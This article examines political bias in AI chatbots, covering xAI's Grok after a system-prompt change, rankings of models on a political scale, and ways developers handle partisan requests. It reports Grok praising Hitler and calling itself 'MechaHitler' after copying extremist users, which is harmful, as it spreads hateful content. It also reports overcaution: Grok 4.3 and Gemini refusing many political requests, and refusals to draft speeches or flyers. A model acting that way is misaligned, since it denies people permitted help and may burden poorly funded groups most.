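Elon Musk's xAI marketed Grok as a chatbot with fewer political restrictions. In early July 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Within days, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

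xAI removed the instruction, deleted posts and apologized. It blamed a faulty update to the software around the model, which had been live for about 16 hours. According to xAI, the update included instructions to be unafraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, so Grok copied extremist users. A company can therefore cause serious harm by loosening a guardrail with a few broad sentences, even if it leaves the model itself unchanged.

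The same month, Musk promised to fix Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilization. Brookings cites a *New York Times* comparison of the May and July versions in which more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. In Brookings' own tests, Grok had also moved right on one political quiz, but another quiz still classified it as an "establishment liberal".

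Grok 4.3, a 2026 version, does seem to have moved away from its rivals' politics. Phan and colleagues asked models to choose between policy proposals and placed them on a scale with simulated American politicians. Bernie Sanders was at −11.4 and Donald Trump at 9.7. GPT-5.5 was at −8.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 at −5.0, while Grok 4.3 was at 3.0, the only commercial model on the Republican side. (The researchers left out Gemini because it almost always refused to choose.)

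Grok 4.3 was closer to the middle of that scale than the other two, yet it was also the least even-handed of the five leading models and refused the most requests. Shifting a model's average opinion is evidently a different task from getting it to help both sides equally. xAI's scores for balanced tone rose from 27% with Grok 4 to 47% with Grok 4.1 Fast, then fell to 37% with Grok 4.2 and 25% with Grok 4.3.

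Other alternatives have had similar trouble. In Brookings' tests, the only outlets cited by Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's social network Truth Social, were a handful that lean conservative. It still gave left-leaning quiz answers, probably because it runs on the mainstream search tool Perplexity. Brookings found Gab's Arya the most conservative of seven chatbots on multiple-choice quizzes, but in the *Post*'s later test, most of its one-sided answers to open questions favoured the left. A company can apparently train a chatbot to choose conservative options without changing how it answers open questions about politics.

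### Refuse both sides, answer both, or judge each request

A developer that wants to treat both sides fairly can refuse political requests from everyone, answer them all, or judge each on its merits. Anthropic's even-handedness test counts refusing both requests in a pair as a pass, so a chatbot that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI instead counts an unjustified political refusal as a form of bias.

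When a chatbot refuses requests from the left and right equally, users lose little if they wanted only its opinion. Brookings found, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer political quizzes far more often than Sonnet 4 had. Users lose much more when a chatbot refuses to draft speeches or flyers. Those refusals may also hurt one side more than the other, because a well-funded campaign can hire writers and a group of volunteers may not be able to.

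Having a chatbot argue both sides works well when the sides disagree about values, as with the death penalty, because it can write a strong case for each without misleading anyone. It works badly when one side's case depends on a falsehood. For example, a chatbot would have to mislead readers to make an article arguing that Trump won the 2020 election as persuasive as one arguing that Biden won.

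Judging requests on their merits avoids that result, and OpenAI is giving its models more room to do so. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. But conservative critics distrust this kind of judgment. Facebook, for example, banned claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made because it thought they were false.

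A developer can set different policies for different tasks. Its chatbot could withhold its opinions from all users, argue either side of a dispute about values, and make judgments only about factual claims and serious harm. Anthropic's system prompt comes fairly close to this. People would still dispute factual claims, but a company could publish the pairs of requests it deliberately treats differently and explain why. Critics could then challenge specific decisions instead of guessing the company's rules from screenshots.
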